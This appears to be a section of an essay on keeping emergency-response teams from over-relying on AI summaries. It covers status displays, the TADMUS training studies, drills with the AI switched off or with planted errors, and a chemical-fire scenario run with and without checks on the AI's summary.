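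In the flood town, a command display would read "Send both boats to Mill Street." A status display might instead draw the gauge reading as a flat line above the rising depth on Mill Street, so the team could notice for itself that one of the two is odd. The team would also know the reasons for its actions, which makes it easier to change course.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidance Towards Addressing Over-Reliance on AI in Sensemaking*, propose applying the same idea to the group itself. Their display charts how well members claim to understand each topic. The shading is dark where an AI's reading of the discussion agrees with the claim and light where it doesn't. Members can hover over a light area to see the quotations behind it. The proposal is for students and office workers, and Zhao and colleagues have not tested it. A crisis version might show the police and fire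 service cordons on the same map and leave the officers to ask each other why the cordons differ.

Patterns take longer to use than instructions. With fifteen seconds left, as at the escape fire, there is only time for an order. For slightly longer deadlines, TADMUS had a compromise. It showed each planned action as a bar running from the earliest to the latest moment at which the action would work, with a pointer marking where the approaching aircraft was now. An officer could see what to do, how long was left, and why the deadline fell where it did.

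### Drilling with the AI switched off

Given the evidence that unaided skill may fade, teams need some practice without the software so that they can keep acting when it fails. The hours of practice come before an incident, so they take no time away from the response. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists continuous training, often by simulation, among the traits of high-reliability organisations.

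TADMUS included training as well as a display. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the training had improved performance under stress in earlier experiments, most of them with teams of three or five. The version they describe took about five and a half hours. Team members studied decision-making and teamwork, then ran a simulated mission while observers noted examples of good and bad teamwork. The team then replayed the mission, pausing at the critical moments, and worked out for itself what to do differently. In the second round, the member playing the commanding officer led the discussion.

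A planned final experiment would compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. This design can show whether the combination works, but it can't separate the effect of the display from that of the training. It also doesn't test drills with the software switched off, since the trained teams would keep their display.

A useful drill would switch the AI off halfway through rather than at the start, so that the team has to catch up on reports it hasn't been reading. An instructor could also leave the AI on, plant a mistake in its output, and see how long the team takes to find it. This practises catching the AI's mistakes, which a team needs to do more often than take over from it.

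### A chemical fire, run twice

Suppose a warehouse full of swimming-pool chemicals catches fire one evening in a small port. The smoke contains chlorine. A school is north-west of the warehouse, a sports centre is to the south, and Hill Estate, with 600 homes, is to the east. A west wind would blow the smoke onto the estate, and a north wind would blow it onto the sports centre. Four people in the emergency operations centre have these reports.

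| Time (p.m.) | Source | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 6:20 | Airport, 9 km inland | Wind from the west |
| 6:24 | Fire crew at the warehouse | Smoke drifting east |
| 6:31 | Harbour office, 500 metres from the fire | Wind has just turned and is now from the north |
| 6:33 | Caller, sports centre | Strong smell of chlorine, probably the pool |
| 6:35 | Airport | Wind from the west |

The wind change is moving inland from the coast. It reached the harbour at about half past six and won't reach the airport until seven. Each wind report was accurate for its place and time.

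**With an AI summary alone.** At 6:36 the screen reads: "Wind from the west. Smoke moving east over Hill Estate. Advise residents to stay indoors. Open the sports centre for anyone already outside." The model gives a west wind because three reports support it and only one contradicts it. The summary omits the chlorine the caller smelled, which has an innocent explanation. The team issues both orders at 6:38. At 6:50 the sports centre reports people coughing, and the team assumes they breathed smoke on the estate before leaving. The airport's reading changes at 7:00, and by the time the summary says "Wind from the north" at 7:02, the team has been sending people into the smoke for 24 minutes.

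With three of the arrangements in place, the team states its own interpretation first, keeps one member on the raw reports, and asks the AI for rival explanations. At 6:36 the AI's summary is ready, but nobody opens it until each person has written a sentence about what is happening. Three write that the smoke is going east. The fourth, who has been reading the raw reports, writes that the harbour has a north wind and that the sports centre smells of chlorine.

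By 6:37 the team knows that its members disagree. The leader tells both Hill Estate and the sports centre to keep people indoors, shut the windows and turn off the ventilation. That order makes sense whichever way the wind is blowing, so it doesn't have to wait. Then the leader opens the summary and asks the AI for other explanations and for evidence that would refute them.

| Explanation | Evidence against it | What would refute it |
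|---|---|---|
| West wind everywhere; the harbour reading is wrong | Smell at the sports centre | Fire crew sees smoke going south |
| North wind near the coast that has not reached the airport | None, since the airport is 9 km away | Fire crew still sees smoke going east |

One radio call to the crew can settle which way the smoke is moving. The crew's last report on it is 14 minutes old, and nobody has asked for an update since. The team calls, and at 6:41 the crew answers that the smoke has been moving south for about ten minutes. At 6:42 the team opens the school as a shelter, four minutes later than it opened the sports centre in the first run.

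This example favours the arrangements, just as the flood example favoured the raw reports. A good model might have compared the times and distances itself and got the wind right at 6:36. The reader might have accepted that the smell came from the pool, leaving only the harbour's report to argue from. And if the harbour's instrument really had been faulty, people outdoors on Hill Estate would have waited an extra four minutes for somewhere to go, with no benefit.

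If the fire crew had been too busy to answer, the team would have had two explanations and no way to choose between them. It could still have chosen a shelter, because the school is out of the smoke in both a west wind and a north wind.
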